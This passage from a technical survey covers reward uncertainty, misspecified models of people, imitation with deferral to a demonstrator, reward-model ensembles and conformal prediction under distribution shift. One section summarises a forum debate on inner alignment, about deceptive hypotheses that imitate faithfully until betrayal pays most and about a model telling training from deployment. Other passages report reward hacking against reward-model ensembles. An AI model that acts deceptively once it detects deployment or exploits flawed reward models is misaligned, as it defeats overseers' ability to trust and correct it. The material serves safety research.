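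They start from universal inference, an earlier method that assumes little beyond realizability. It splits the data in half and uses one half to pick a pilot estimate, such as the best-fitting candidate. It then computes how probable each candidate makes the other half, and keeps every candidate whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the pilot's. If the truth is in the class, the ratio of the pilot's probability to the truth's averages at most 1, by the same cancellation that produces the posterior floor. The ratio therefore exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is when the truth is dropped, with probability at most $\alpha$.

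This cancellation fails when none of the candidates generated the data. In one of the paper's examples, a coin lands heads very slightly more than half the time, and the only candidates are "heads a quarter of the time" and "heads three-quarters of the time", so the three-quarters candidate is slightly closer to the truth. With 1,000 tosses and $\alpha = 0.05$, the pilot estimate, which uses 500 of the tosses, is the quarter candidate about half the time. In about 45% of those cases, the other 500 tosses rule out the three-quarters candidate. A nominal 95% set therefore misses the closer candidate about 22% of the time.

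The choice matters little in that example, since the two candidates are almost equally bad. Another example is more troubling because the closest candidate depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 cases, and the only candidates are "it never happens" and "it happens half the time". Under Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure based on likelihoods, "half the time" is closer, because a single occurrence would be impossible under "never". Under total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, "never" is closer, since it is off by 0.0001 and "half the time" is off by 0.4999.

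Park and colleagues therefore let the statistician choose the measure of distance, $\rho$. They replace the likelihood comparison with tests of whether a candidate fits the data worse than the pilot does, designed to tolerate a false model. If $P^*$ is the process that generates the data and $\tilde P$ the member of the class with the smallest distance $\rho(P^*, \tilde P)$, they aim for

$$\Pr(\tilde P \in C) \ge 1-\alpha$$

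for every $P^*$ in a broad family that extends well beyond the class. Some of their sets achieve this exactly and others approximately.

Because $P^*$ generated the past data, $\tilde P$ is the closest candidate on past situations, but it may not be the closest after a distribution shift. Suppose the designers want the coin, but the class contains only "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the coin within 30 seconds". In training, 3% of successful endings take longer than 30 seconds. The right-hand-end candidate makes no errors on training endings, so it is the closest by any reasonable measure. The 30-second candidate matches all of 500 correct labels on successful endings with probability $0.97^{500}$, about one in four million, so it is almost certainly discarded. Once the coin moves, the right-hand-end candidate gives full reward to runs that ignore the coin, while the 30-second candidate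 would have been wrong only on slow runs.

Closeness is useful to the worst-case rule only if it holds wherever the agent might go. If some candidate $\tilde R$ in $S$ gives every policy a value within $\eta$ of its true value, then

$$J(\pi, R^*) \ge V_S(\pi) - \eta \quad\text{for every policy } \pi,$$

and a small $\eta$ costs little. On the training levels, $\eta$ is zero for "reach the right-hand end". On levels with displaced coins, it can be as large as the value of the coin.

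### Wrong models of the person

Including $R^*$ in the class does not protect against a wrong model of how people act on their preferences. Any method that infers rewards from behaviour needs such a behavioural model, which maps each reward function to the policy that a person with those preferences would follow. Some models assume that people act optimally, while "Boltzmann-rational" models assume that people choose better options exponentially more often.

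Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the behavioural model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the rankings are reversed. They call a distance of 0.5 very large. It corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two functions once the parts that don't affect the ranking are removed.

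One of their theorems implies that, for any continuous behavioural model, two reward functions can be at a distance arbitrarily close to 1 while the behaviour they produce differs by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1 who values the left of two doors 0.01 more than the right one picks the left door 50.25% of the time. With the preference reversed, that falls to 49.75%. A habit of turning right that shifts behaviour by half a percentage point would make the learner infer the opposite preference, and more data would make it more confident in that error.

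A learner can guard against such habits by keeping every reward function whose predicted behaviour is within, say, one percentage point of what it observes. This set contains $R^*$ whenever the model's error is no larger than that. But it also contains the reverse preference, so the set doesn't determine which door is better.

Misjudging how much people discount the future has similar consequences. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, the distance can reach 0.5 in any environment where actions matter. The cause is potential shaping, a reward change that leaves behaviour unchanged under one discount factor but not necessarily under another. If the person discounts at 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in some state leaves a spurious reward of $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ each time the agent enters it.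 The same result holds for any error in the assumed dynamics. A wrong temperature in a Boltzmann-rational model, however, is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward.

These worst-case results show that some reward functions mislead the learner, but not how common such functions are. The doors example is also less alarming than its distance of 1 suggests, because the measure ignores how much the person cares. The discounting result is harder to dismiss, since the spurious reward can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate point out that a smaller class of reward functions could exclude the misleading ones, but someone would then have to ensure that this class still contains the true reward.

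Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't solve the problem. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a single dataset of behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to identify both what a person wants and how the person falls short of it.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

One response is to imitate a person instead of inferring rewards, and to ask that person for help in doubtful cases. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an algorithm that does this. Its hypotheses are the demonstrator's possible policies, each with a prior probability that the algorithm updates whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

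At each step, the imitator selects the leading hypotheses using the ranking rule that Bengio and colleagues later used for their bound on harm. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives to the demonstrator taking that action. It hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one leading hypothesis predicts "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with 0.3, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.1.

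As long as the true policy is among the leaders, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The posterior floor keeps the true policy among the leaders at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true policy's prior probability and $\alpha$ is the threshold in the ranking rule. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

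This does not require new situations to resemble old ones. In CoinRun, hypotheses that made the same predictions while the coin was at the wall would make different ones once it moved, and the imitator would ask the demonstrator what to do. The drawback is that training never ends, because the demonstrator has to remain available.

The paper includes a toy example in which a travel agent picks restaurant features for three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The class contains $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible policies, including the true one, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

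The theory is far more pessimistic than the example. The theorem on requests bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking by

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the toy example, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $w$ is a weakness, and they don't know whether a better bound is possible.

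They also accept that realizability will fail in practice. In theory, the class can include every computer program that computes a policy, but any practical model of a person will differ from the person. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a disaster if the best approximation in the class makes that disaster unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

### When wrong hypotheses rank higher

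The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented this work to the AI safety community and prompted a long debate. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training produces a model with its own goals, which behaves well as long as doing so serves those goals. For a Bayesian learner, such a model is a hypothesis that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would do the most damage.

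Commenters first questioned how often the learner would have to ask for help. Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses, only one of which is right, and a series of $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis is inconsistent with the correct action. The learner can't tell the decisions apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of requests grows in proportion to $1/w$.

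The post's author replied that real hypotheses would not be so well spread out. Most wrong hypotheses fail early, so each observation should eliminate a large share of them, and after that the overhead depends only on how probable the treacherous hypotheses are relative to the true one. He guessed that the true one would be simpler, because a treacherous hypothesis has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a short program might generate a capable reasoner that then models the human, and that this could take fewer bits than describing the human directly. If the true hypothesis took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the treacherous one would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as probable.

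A different commenter sketched an algorithm in which the number of requests depends on this ratio. Suppose all the malign hypotheses together have a prior probability of at most $\epsilon$, and the true one has at least $\delta$. The algorithm predicts whichever of two actions has more prior weight, provided that the lead exceeds $\epsilon$ or no surviving hypothesis supports the alternative. Otherwise it asks. Each early request halves the surviving weight, and each later one removes at least one hypothesis. With deterministic hypotheses, the algorithm makes roughly $\log_2(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ requests. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this is about 20 + 1,000. The second term becomes unworkably large if malign hypotheses are vastly more probable than the truth.

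The sharpest disagreement was over whether realizability helps at all. One commenter proposed training a single neural network on many synthetic environments until it learned when to abstain, and argued that under realizability, good performance in training would carry over to deployment. The researcher who coined the term "inner alignment" answered that having a correct model in the class is "cold comfort" if training finds a deceptive one more easily.

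The reply was that, in a Bayesian setting, realizability involves more than whether the class contains the truth, because the error bounds depend on how much prior probability the truth has. One can then treat the real environment as drawn from the same prior as the training environments, in which case a model could not tell training from use. The critic accepted this reading but doubted that the assumption could hold in practice, because he thought any competitive system would have access to enough information, such as text from the internet, to work out whether it was in training or in use.

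The objection holds for a system that keeps only its top-ranked hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.001, and a few wrong hypotheses ranked above it have a combined probability of 0.9. The true hypothesis's share of the total is $0.001/0.901$, or about 0.0011. A system that keeps only the top-ranked hypothesis drops the true one, and so does a system that uses Cohen and colleagues' rule with $\alpha = 0.01$. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the rule keeps the true hypothesis, which can then block any action that is wrong under it. So realizability helps only if the system keeps hypotheses far enough down the ranking.

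Neural network training usually returns one model and does not rank hypotheses. Participants in the debate suggested approximating the top few hypotheses by training several networks from different random starting points, but the critic expected networks from the same training process to behave almost identically.

### Candidates from an ensemble

Experiments on language models have since tested that expectation. Developers often train a network, called a reward model, on people's comparisons between pairs of answers so that it can score new answers. An ensemble of reward models is in practice a set of candidate reward functions, because each member is one guess at what people want.

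Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. They pretrained five networks on general text, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each network five times on the task's data, using a different seed each time.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation never above 1.2 percentage points. But the familiar data did not determine how they would score unfamiliar answers. When picking the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, both in summarizing and in answering as a helpful assistant.

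Reward models that shared a pretraining seed gave answers more similar scores, even when models from other seeds scored those answers much lower. So five fine-tuned copies of a single network give less protection than their number suggests. In one comparison on summaries, choosing summaries with a single reward model beat the unimproved system 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with a shared pretraining seed reached 87.3%, and one with five different seeds reached 90%. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble, the worst-case rule applied to single answers, was generally worse than averaging.

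Every member of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. After training against the reward models, the assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparison data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models scored quality, and they left out numbers when the reward models scored factual accuracy. In each case, all five reward models gave these outputs high scores. An agent that maximized the worst-case score over the ensemble would have had no sign of the problem, because none of the five was the reward that people wanted.

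Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. They penalize a policy for moving towards answers on which the models' scores vary. In a simulated problem with three possible answers, the trained policy had a 39% chance of being worse than the starting policy when training ignored this variance, and a 0.15% chance when training accounted for it.

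Their theory assumes that each model's score equals the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero. This amounts to assuming realizability, since it centres the models' scores on the true reward. If all ten models overrate long answers by the same two points, their scores don't vary, so the penalty is zero.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such a shared error. If three judges all give an answer an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may overrate it by 3 points. The scores, and so the judges' agreement, are the same in both cases. This is the two-worlds argument applied to judges instead of training data.

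Correlation also limits how much extra judges add. If $J$ judges make errors of equal size with average correlation $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In an audit with small models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

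They also compared ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. The panel chose slightly better answers than single judges, but no rule, including taking the minimum, clearly beat the plain average. The system that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could not have detected small differences.

Detecting an error that the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the judges' error that uses two outside signals whose errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of answers, their bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

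### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Another way to produce candidates is to have a generator, such as a language model, propose them one at a time. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the generator's next proposal will be one it has not made before.

The classical Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If a generator makes 100 proposals and 12 candidates appear exactly once, the estimate is $12/100 = 12\%$. This works because a draw is new relative to the other 99 exactly when its candidate appears only once, which is true of 12 of the 100 draws. If the draws are independent, the average of this fraction over repeated experiments exactly equals the average missing mass after 99 draws.

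The missing-mass estimate describes only the generator. If a generator can express rewards only in terms of positions in a level, the coin reward has probability zero and contributes nothing to the missing mass. After enough draws, every candidate will have appeared several times and the estimate will be close to zero, even though $R^*$ is still absent. A low estimate is a good reason to stop sampling from this generator, but it is not evidence that the candidates include $R^*$.

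In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) sample answers to each question from a language model and return a set of them, to which they can add an "everything else" label that covers every answer the model has not produced. They use missing-mass estimates to decide when to stop sampling and when to add the label. Because they calibrate on questions with known answers, coverage holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration ones.

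How often a method adds the label "everything else" reflects how often the generator misses the correct answer. Suppose the model's samples include the correct answer for 70% of questions. Without the label, the sets can cover the correct answer for at most 70% of questions. To reach 90%, a method has to add the label to at least 20% of the sets, and 20% is enough only if all of those sets are for questions where the samples miss the correct answer. If it added the label at random, it would need to add it to two-thirds of the sets.

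Open-set conformal methods address the same gap by allowing for a correct label that no earlier case had. The count of labels seen once is useful here too. Suppose a company has records of 100 earlier games and the designers' final reward for each, and 12 of those rewards occurred only once. If the next game's reward is also new, 13 of the 101 games will have one-off rewards. When the games are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to be any of the 101, so it is one of the 13 with probability $13/101$, or about 12.9%. A method that must cover the next reward 95% of the time therefore cannot safely rule out a new one, but a method that needs only 80% coverage can.

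Here the labels come from people, so a reward that no generator would propose still counts. But the calculation fails if the next game is unlike the earlier ones, for example because it is the first in which the coin moves. When "everything else" is in the set, the worst-case rule has no lower bound because the unseen reward could be anything, so the label is more useful as a reason to consult the designers.

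### When no fact settles the extension

An intended reward can also be missing because nobody has formed one, as Armstrong's view of human values suggests. Liberty is a plausible example. People who are free to do what they want at the moment can usually also carry out their considered plans, but a gambler who has signed up to be barred from casinos and now asks to be let in can't do both. Extending liberty to this case could mean admitting the gambler or enforcing the ban, and someone who sincerely values liberty may never have had a view on which kind of freedom matters more.

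For such a concept, one could define $R^*$ as the reward the designers would choose if asked. The claim that the candidate set contains $R^*$ is then a prediction about a future decision, so it can have a probability. But the designers' answer may depend on who asks, when, and with what examples, so the guarantee would have to specify how they are asked as well as who they are.

Alternatively, one could accept several extrapolations as correct. Let $A$ be the set of acceptable reward functions. A strong guarantee would require $S$ to contain all of $A$. A policy's worst-case value over $S$ is then a lower bound on its value under every acceptable extrapolation, so the gambler's agent would have to find something that respects both his plan and his present wish. A weaker guarantee would require $S$ to contain at least one member of $A$, and the lower bound would then hold for that member.

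The weaker version allows smaller sets. When ten extrapolations fit the data equally well and only one was right, a 95% set had to contain at least 9.5 of them on average. If three are acceptable but the system doesn't know which, it can pick six of the ten at random. The probability that it misses all three is $7/210$, or about 3.3%, because they would all have to be among the four it leaves out.

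This relaxation requires a judgment about what is acceptable, which the data cannot supply. It also needs care, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis, as a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* warns. An agent might persuade the gambler to lock away his savings because his considered plans matter, and later help him borrow money to gamble because his present wishes matter. Each step follows from an acceptable view of liberty, but neither view supports both steps. The worst-case rule avoids this if the agent scores its whole course of action under each candidate, because the lower bound then comes from applying one extrapolation throughout.

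## Guarantees that assume a limit on the shift

Unlike the version space and the posterior floor, conformal prediction doesn't require the intended reward to be on a list of candidates, but its coverage depends on new cases resembling old ones. Several methods loosen that condition. Some assume the designers know the shift exactly, and others assume it is small or belongs to a family described in advance. Like ordinary conformal prediction, they cover the designers' next judgment, not $R^*$ itself.

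### Giving old cases new weights

Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 2% of the old CoinRun levels and in half of the levels that appear after release. Ordinary levels are then about half as common as before ($0.50/0.98 \approx 0.51$), and displaced-coin levels are 25 times as common. This factor is the likelihood ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of situation } x \text{ in the new setting}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the old setting}}.$$

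Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use this ratio to restore the conformal guarantee. In the ordinary method with 99 calibration situations, each calibration error carries a weight of 1/100. The new situation's error carries the remaining 1/100, and since nobody knows that error yet, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold for 90% coverage is the smallest value with at least 90% of the weight at or below it. The weighted method keeps this recipe but changes the weights to

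$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the weight at infinity. If the ratio is right and the correct judgment of each situation stays the same, the resulting set contains that judgment with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any sample size and any underlying model. A constant error in the ratio does no harm because it cancels.

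To see why this works, suppose the 99 old cases and the new one are written on cards, each with its situation and its correct judgment, and shuffled. Without a shift, each card has a 1/100 chance of being the new case. Under a covariate shift, judgments depend on situations in the same way in both settings, so a card's chance depends only on how much more common its situation has become, and card $i$ is the new one with probability proportional to $w(X_i)$. The new case's error is therefore a random draw from the 100 errors with these weights, and it is at or below their weighted 90% quantile at least 90% of the time.

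The same reasoning works for a label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but the situations that go with each answer stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit that version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that in either case the new setting cannot depend on the calibration data. An agent that picks its levels after learning from the designers' ratings therefore breaks the assumption.

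### When one case outweighs the rest

If the 99 calibration situations all have weight 1, the threshold depends on the weight of the new one:

- At a weight of 1, it is the 90th smallest error, as in the ordinary method.
- At a weight of 5, the weights total 104, and 90% of that is 93.6, so the threshold is the 94th smallest error.
- At a weight of 11, the total is 110, and the 99 known errors make up exactly 90% of it, so the threshold is the largest of them.
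- Above 11, infinity has more than 10% of the weight, and the method returns the trivial set.

The ratio averages 1 over the old setting, so a situation with ratio $w$ needs about $9w$ calibration cases for an informative 90% set and about $19w$ for a 95% set. A displaced-coin level with a ratio of 25 therefore needs about 225 cases for a 90% set. If the designers have rated 99 levels and two of them have displaced coins, a new displaced-coin level puts 20% of the weight at infinity and gets the trivial set, while a new ordinary level puts only 0.5% there and gets a finite threshold.

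The finite threshold can still be very large. The two displaced levels in the calibration set each have a quarter of the weight, so if the model misjudged both badly, a 90% threshold has to cover both errors, and the ordinary levels get wide sets too. The effective sample size, commonly computed as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 8 for these 99 levels.

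Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some wing conditions became much more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% sets covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and sets that used the true ratio covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift, but no more than one would expect from the smaller effective sample.

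### When the ratio is an estimate

In practice, someone has to estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones, which requires no judgments of the new ones. If the classifier gives a situation probability $\hat p$ of being new, the odds $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ are proportional to the estimated ratio. In the wing experiment, two kinds of classifier each produced 91.0% coverage on average. The test was easy, with only five features and a shift of exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes.

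An estimated ratio is the exact ratio for some other new setting. So if the estimate comes from separate data, coverage in the real new setting falls short of 90% by at most the total variation distance between the two settings' distributions of situations. But nobody can certify that this distance is small without further assumptions, because Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out useful finite-sample guarantees when the ratio is unknown.

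A trivial set warns that the old data contain too few relevant cases, but it appears only if the estimated ratio is large enough. If the classifier receives the layout of each level but not the coin's position, it can't tell displaced-coin levels from old ones, so every estimated ratio is close to 1 and the method behaves like ordinary conformal prediction. For a run that ends at the right-hand wall without the coin, the set will probably be {success}, with no warning that the old data are inadequate.

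A classifier may detect the change and still not produce the warning. In about 2% of cases, one of Tibshirani and colleagues' classifiers gave a probability of 1 that a situation was new, which makes the estimated ratio infinite. To avoid numerical problems, they capped the probability at 0.99 and so the ratio at 99. That was reasonable in their experiment, because every shifted case came from the same pool as the old ones and had a finite true ratio. But if no old level had a displaced coin, a probability of 1 would be correct for a level that has one. With the cap, such a level gets a falsely reassuring finite threshold once the calibration weights add up to 891, which is more likely with a larger calibration set.

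Without a cap, a situation that was impossible in the old setting has an infinite ratio. All the weight is then at infinity, and the set includes every candidate. The theorem excludes such situations.

### Small shifts of unknown form

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't require the ratio. The user chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each old case before seeing the data, usually giving recent cases more weight, and the new case has weight 1. Coverage is then at least

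$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of cases, including the new one, and $Z^i$ is that sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 if the swap is undetectable and 1 if it can always be detected. For independent cases, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

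This condition is weaker than near-exchangeability. Suppose two designers take turns rating levels, and one approves 52% of them and the other 48%. Over thousands of ratings the alternation becomes obvious, so the sequence is far from exchangeable. But swapping two ratings is hard to notice, so the bound limits the loss of coverage to eight percentage points.

If the distribution drifts steadily, so that the one from $t$ steps ago is within $\epsilon t$ of the current one, and the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ per step, coverage falls by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is two percentage points. If the distribution changed abruptly $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, the coverage loss is at most $\rho^k$, which for $\rho = 0.99$ is 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300.

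A smaller $\rho$ reduces the influence of the old distribution faster, but it also reduces the effective sample size. At $\rho = 0.9$, the weights of all past cases add up to slightly less than 9, however many there are. The new case has weight 1, which is placed at infinity. That is more than 10% of the total weight, so every 90% set contains every candidate.

Barber and colleagues used $\rho = 0.99$ in their experiments. In simulations with two abrupt changes, ordinary 90% sets covered 83.5% of new cases, and weighted sets covered 88.4%. Also giving recent cases more weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 90.6% and made the sets narrower than the ordinary ones. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the three methods covered 85.2%, 89.0% and 89.3%, respectively. Shuffling the electricity records, which makes them exchangeable, raised the ordinary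 method's coverage to 89.9%. In all these experiments, the correct answer to each case became available before the next prediction, so the recent data always included answers from the current distribution.

A level with a displaced coin has no such neighbours in the calibration data if the coin was always at the wall. Anyone could spot the swap, so every distance is 1. The weights $p_i$ add up to $1-p_{\text{new}}$, so the bound becomes

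$$1-\alpha-(1-p_{\text{new}}) = p_{\text{new}}-\alpha.$$

This guarantee is positive only if $p_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\alpha$, which is exactly when the method returns the trivial set, so no choice of weights gives both an informative set and a positive guarantee.

Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper bound, based on how much a swap changes the model's errors rather than the cases. This can help if the shift affects features that don't matter to the model's accuracy. In CoinRun, though, for a model that has learned "reach the right-hand end", moving the coin will make the errors much larger if the designers meant the coin, and won't change them if they meant the right-hand end. The bound depends on $R^*$, so nobody can calculate it without judgments of the new levels.

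### A budget for novelty

The total variation bound is more useful when entirely new situations are rare. If 5% of new levels have a displaced coin and the rest are like the old ones, the total variation distance between old and new levels is 0.05. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that when calibration cases are independent, coverage changes by at most this distance. A 90% method therefore still covers at least 85% of new levels. It could meet this bound while missing every level with a displaced coin, since $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$.

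Designers who can limit the distance to $\epsilon$ can aim for coverage of $1-\alpha+\epsilon$ and still have $1-\alpha$ after the shift. With a 5% limit, a method that aims for 95% keeps 90%. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $\alpha$, the target is 100%, and a method that makes no other assumptions has to return the trivial set. For a 90% guarantee, this happens when the limit is 10%.

The limit on the shift is much tighter for a candidate set. Covering 50 situations at once with 90% probability leaves an error rate of only 0.002 for each, so each situation's distribution has to be within 0.002 of the old one. The weighted method with a known ratio can handle larger shifts. A situation with ratio 5 needs about 2,500 calibration cases ($499 \times 5$), which is a lot but feasible.

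### Comparing errors instead of situations

Total variation is hard to estimate from samples, and it can be 1 even if a shift changes every error only slightly. Correia and Louizos use the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the theory of optimal transport. For two distributions of scores, it is the average distance one has to move the scores to turn one distribution into the other. They bound the total coverage gap, which is the difference between the old and new coverage averaged over all values of $\alpha$:

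$$\int_0^1 \text{gap}(\alpha)\, d\alpha \;\le\; M\, W_1(P, Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of old and new scores, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and $M$ is the highest density of the old scores. For example, if the old scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the shift raises each by 0.1, then the bound is 0.1. The actual average gap is 0.095.

The average gap over $\alpha$ can be small even when coverage fails seriously at the level someone cares about. If the same shift instead moved every score between 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.95, the average gap would be only 0.06, but just 60% of the new scores would be below 0.9, the threshold for 90% coverage. Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for a single level, but find them less effective for choosing weights.

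Calculating $W_1(P,Q)$ requires correct answers for new cases. For classification problems, they give a second bound that needs only the new cases themselves. The model can score every possible answer, so the true score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Let $Q^{\text{low}}$ and $Q^{\text{high}}$ be the distributions of these two extremes. Then the total gap is at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\Big( W_1(P, Q^{\text{high}}) + W_1(P, Q^{\text{low}}) + \mathbb{E}_{Q^{\text{high}}}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{Q^{\text{low}}}[S] \Big).$$

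They choose weights for the old cases that make this bound, or a tighter version of it, as small as possible.

Suppose a CoinRun classifier gives "success" a probability of at least 0.95 for runs that end at the right-hand wall. If an answer's score is one minus its probability, "success" scores at most 0.05 and "failure" at least 0.95. In the old levels, the coin was at the wall, so "success" was always right. In the new levels, the coin is elsewhere and the runs miss it, so the right answer is "failure".

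If the "success" scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 in both settings, the bound above comes to 19, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. The tighter version gives exactly 0.5, the average gap if every set misses the correct answer, so it correctly allows for total failure.

Reweighting can't prevent this failure. Correia and Louizos put all the weight on old cases and none at infinity, so the threshold is always one of the old scores and never reaches the 0.95 needed to include "failure". They also suggest another pair of distributions, one using a random answer for each case and the other using an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities. This pair gives smaller bounds but no guarantee. The true scores fell between the two in most of their experiments, but they would not in the CoinRun example, because a model that is confidently wrong does worse than random guessing.

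### Every shift in a family

Designers may not know which shift will happen but may be able to describe the possible ones. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, represent a covariate shift by a non-negative function $f$ that makes each situation more or less common in proportion to $f(x)$. For a family $\mathcal{F}$ that combines finitely many known functions, a randomized version of their method satisfies

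$$\Pr_f\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every non-negative } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

The threshold varies with the situation, so the sets can be wider where the model is less accurate. Unlike the weighted method, this approach doesn't require the designers to say which shift in the family will occur. Tibshirani and colleagues' setting is the special case where the family contains only one shift.

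If the family consists of groups of situations and their mixtures, the method without randomization covers each group $G$ with probability between $1-\alpha$ and

$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\Pr(X \in G)},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. For example, suppose that in the old levels the coin is equally likely to be on any of the ten tiles nearest the wall, and the designers make each tile a group. With 1,999 rated levels, the last term is $10/(2000 \times 0.1) = 0.05$, so coverage is between 90% and 95% for each tile. It then also holds for any mixture of the ten, including one in which the coin is always on the tenth tile.

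The guarantee doesn't cover a coin on the eleventh tile. A shift to that tile would need a function $f$ that is zero on all the old situations, and multiplying their probabilities by zero doesn't produce a distribution. Since $f$ can only change how common the old situations are, enlarging the family doesn't help.

Very flexible families of shifts, which can approximate any covariate shift within the old support, cannot have exact coverage, for the same reasons that coverage cannot be guaranteed in each individual situation. For these families, Gibbs and colleagues instead estimate their sets' coverage under a given shift. In a simulated example with two shifts, the estimates matched the actual coverage. Designers can use such estimates to see that some shifts will be worse than others, but they still don't have the 90% guarantee.

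### Harder questions in reward-based training

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of how coverage changes as problems get harder. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a language model writes a group of answers to each question, typically 32 in these experiments, and training favours answers that earn more reward than the rest of the group. C-GRPO uses conformal prediction to decide how many answers each question needs, collecting 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and stopping as soon as its prediction set contains exactly one answer.

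For questions with a definite answer, the conformal score depends on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose that, of eight samples, five say 42, two say 40 and one says 12. If the correct answer is 40, its score is 5/8, the share of samples with more common answers, plus a random fraction of its own 2/8. An answer that never appears has a score of 1. Fayyazi and colleagues prove the usual conformal guarantee for a fixed model, a fixed group size and independent questions from one source. Under these conditions, the set contains the correct answer to the next question with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chosen error rate.

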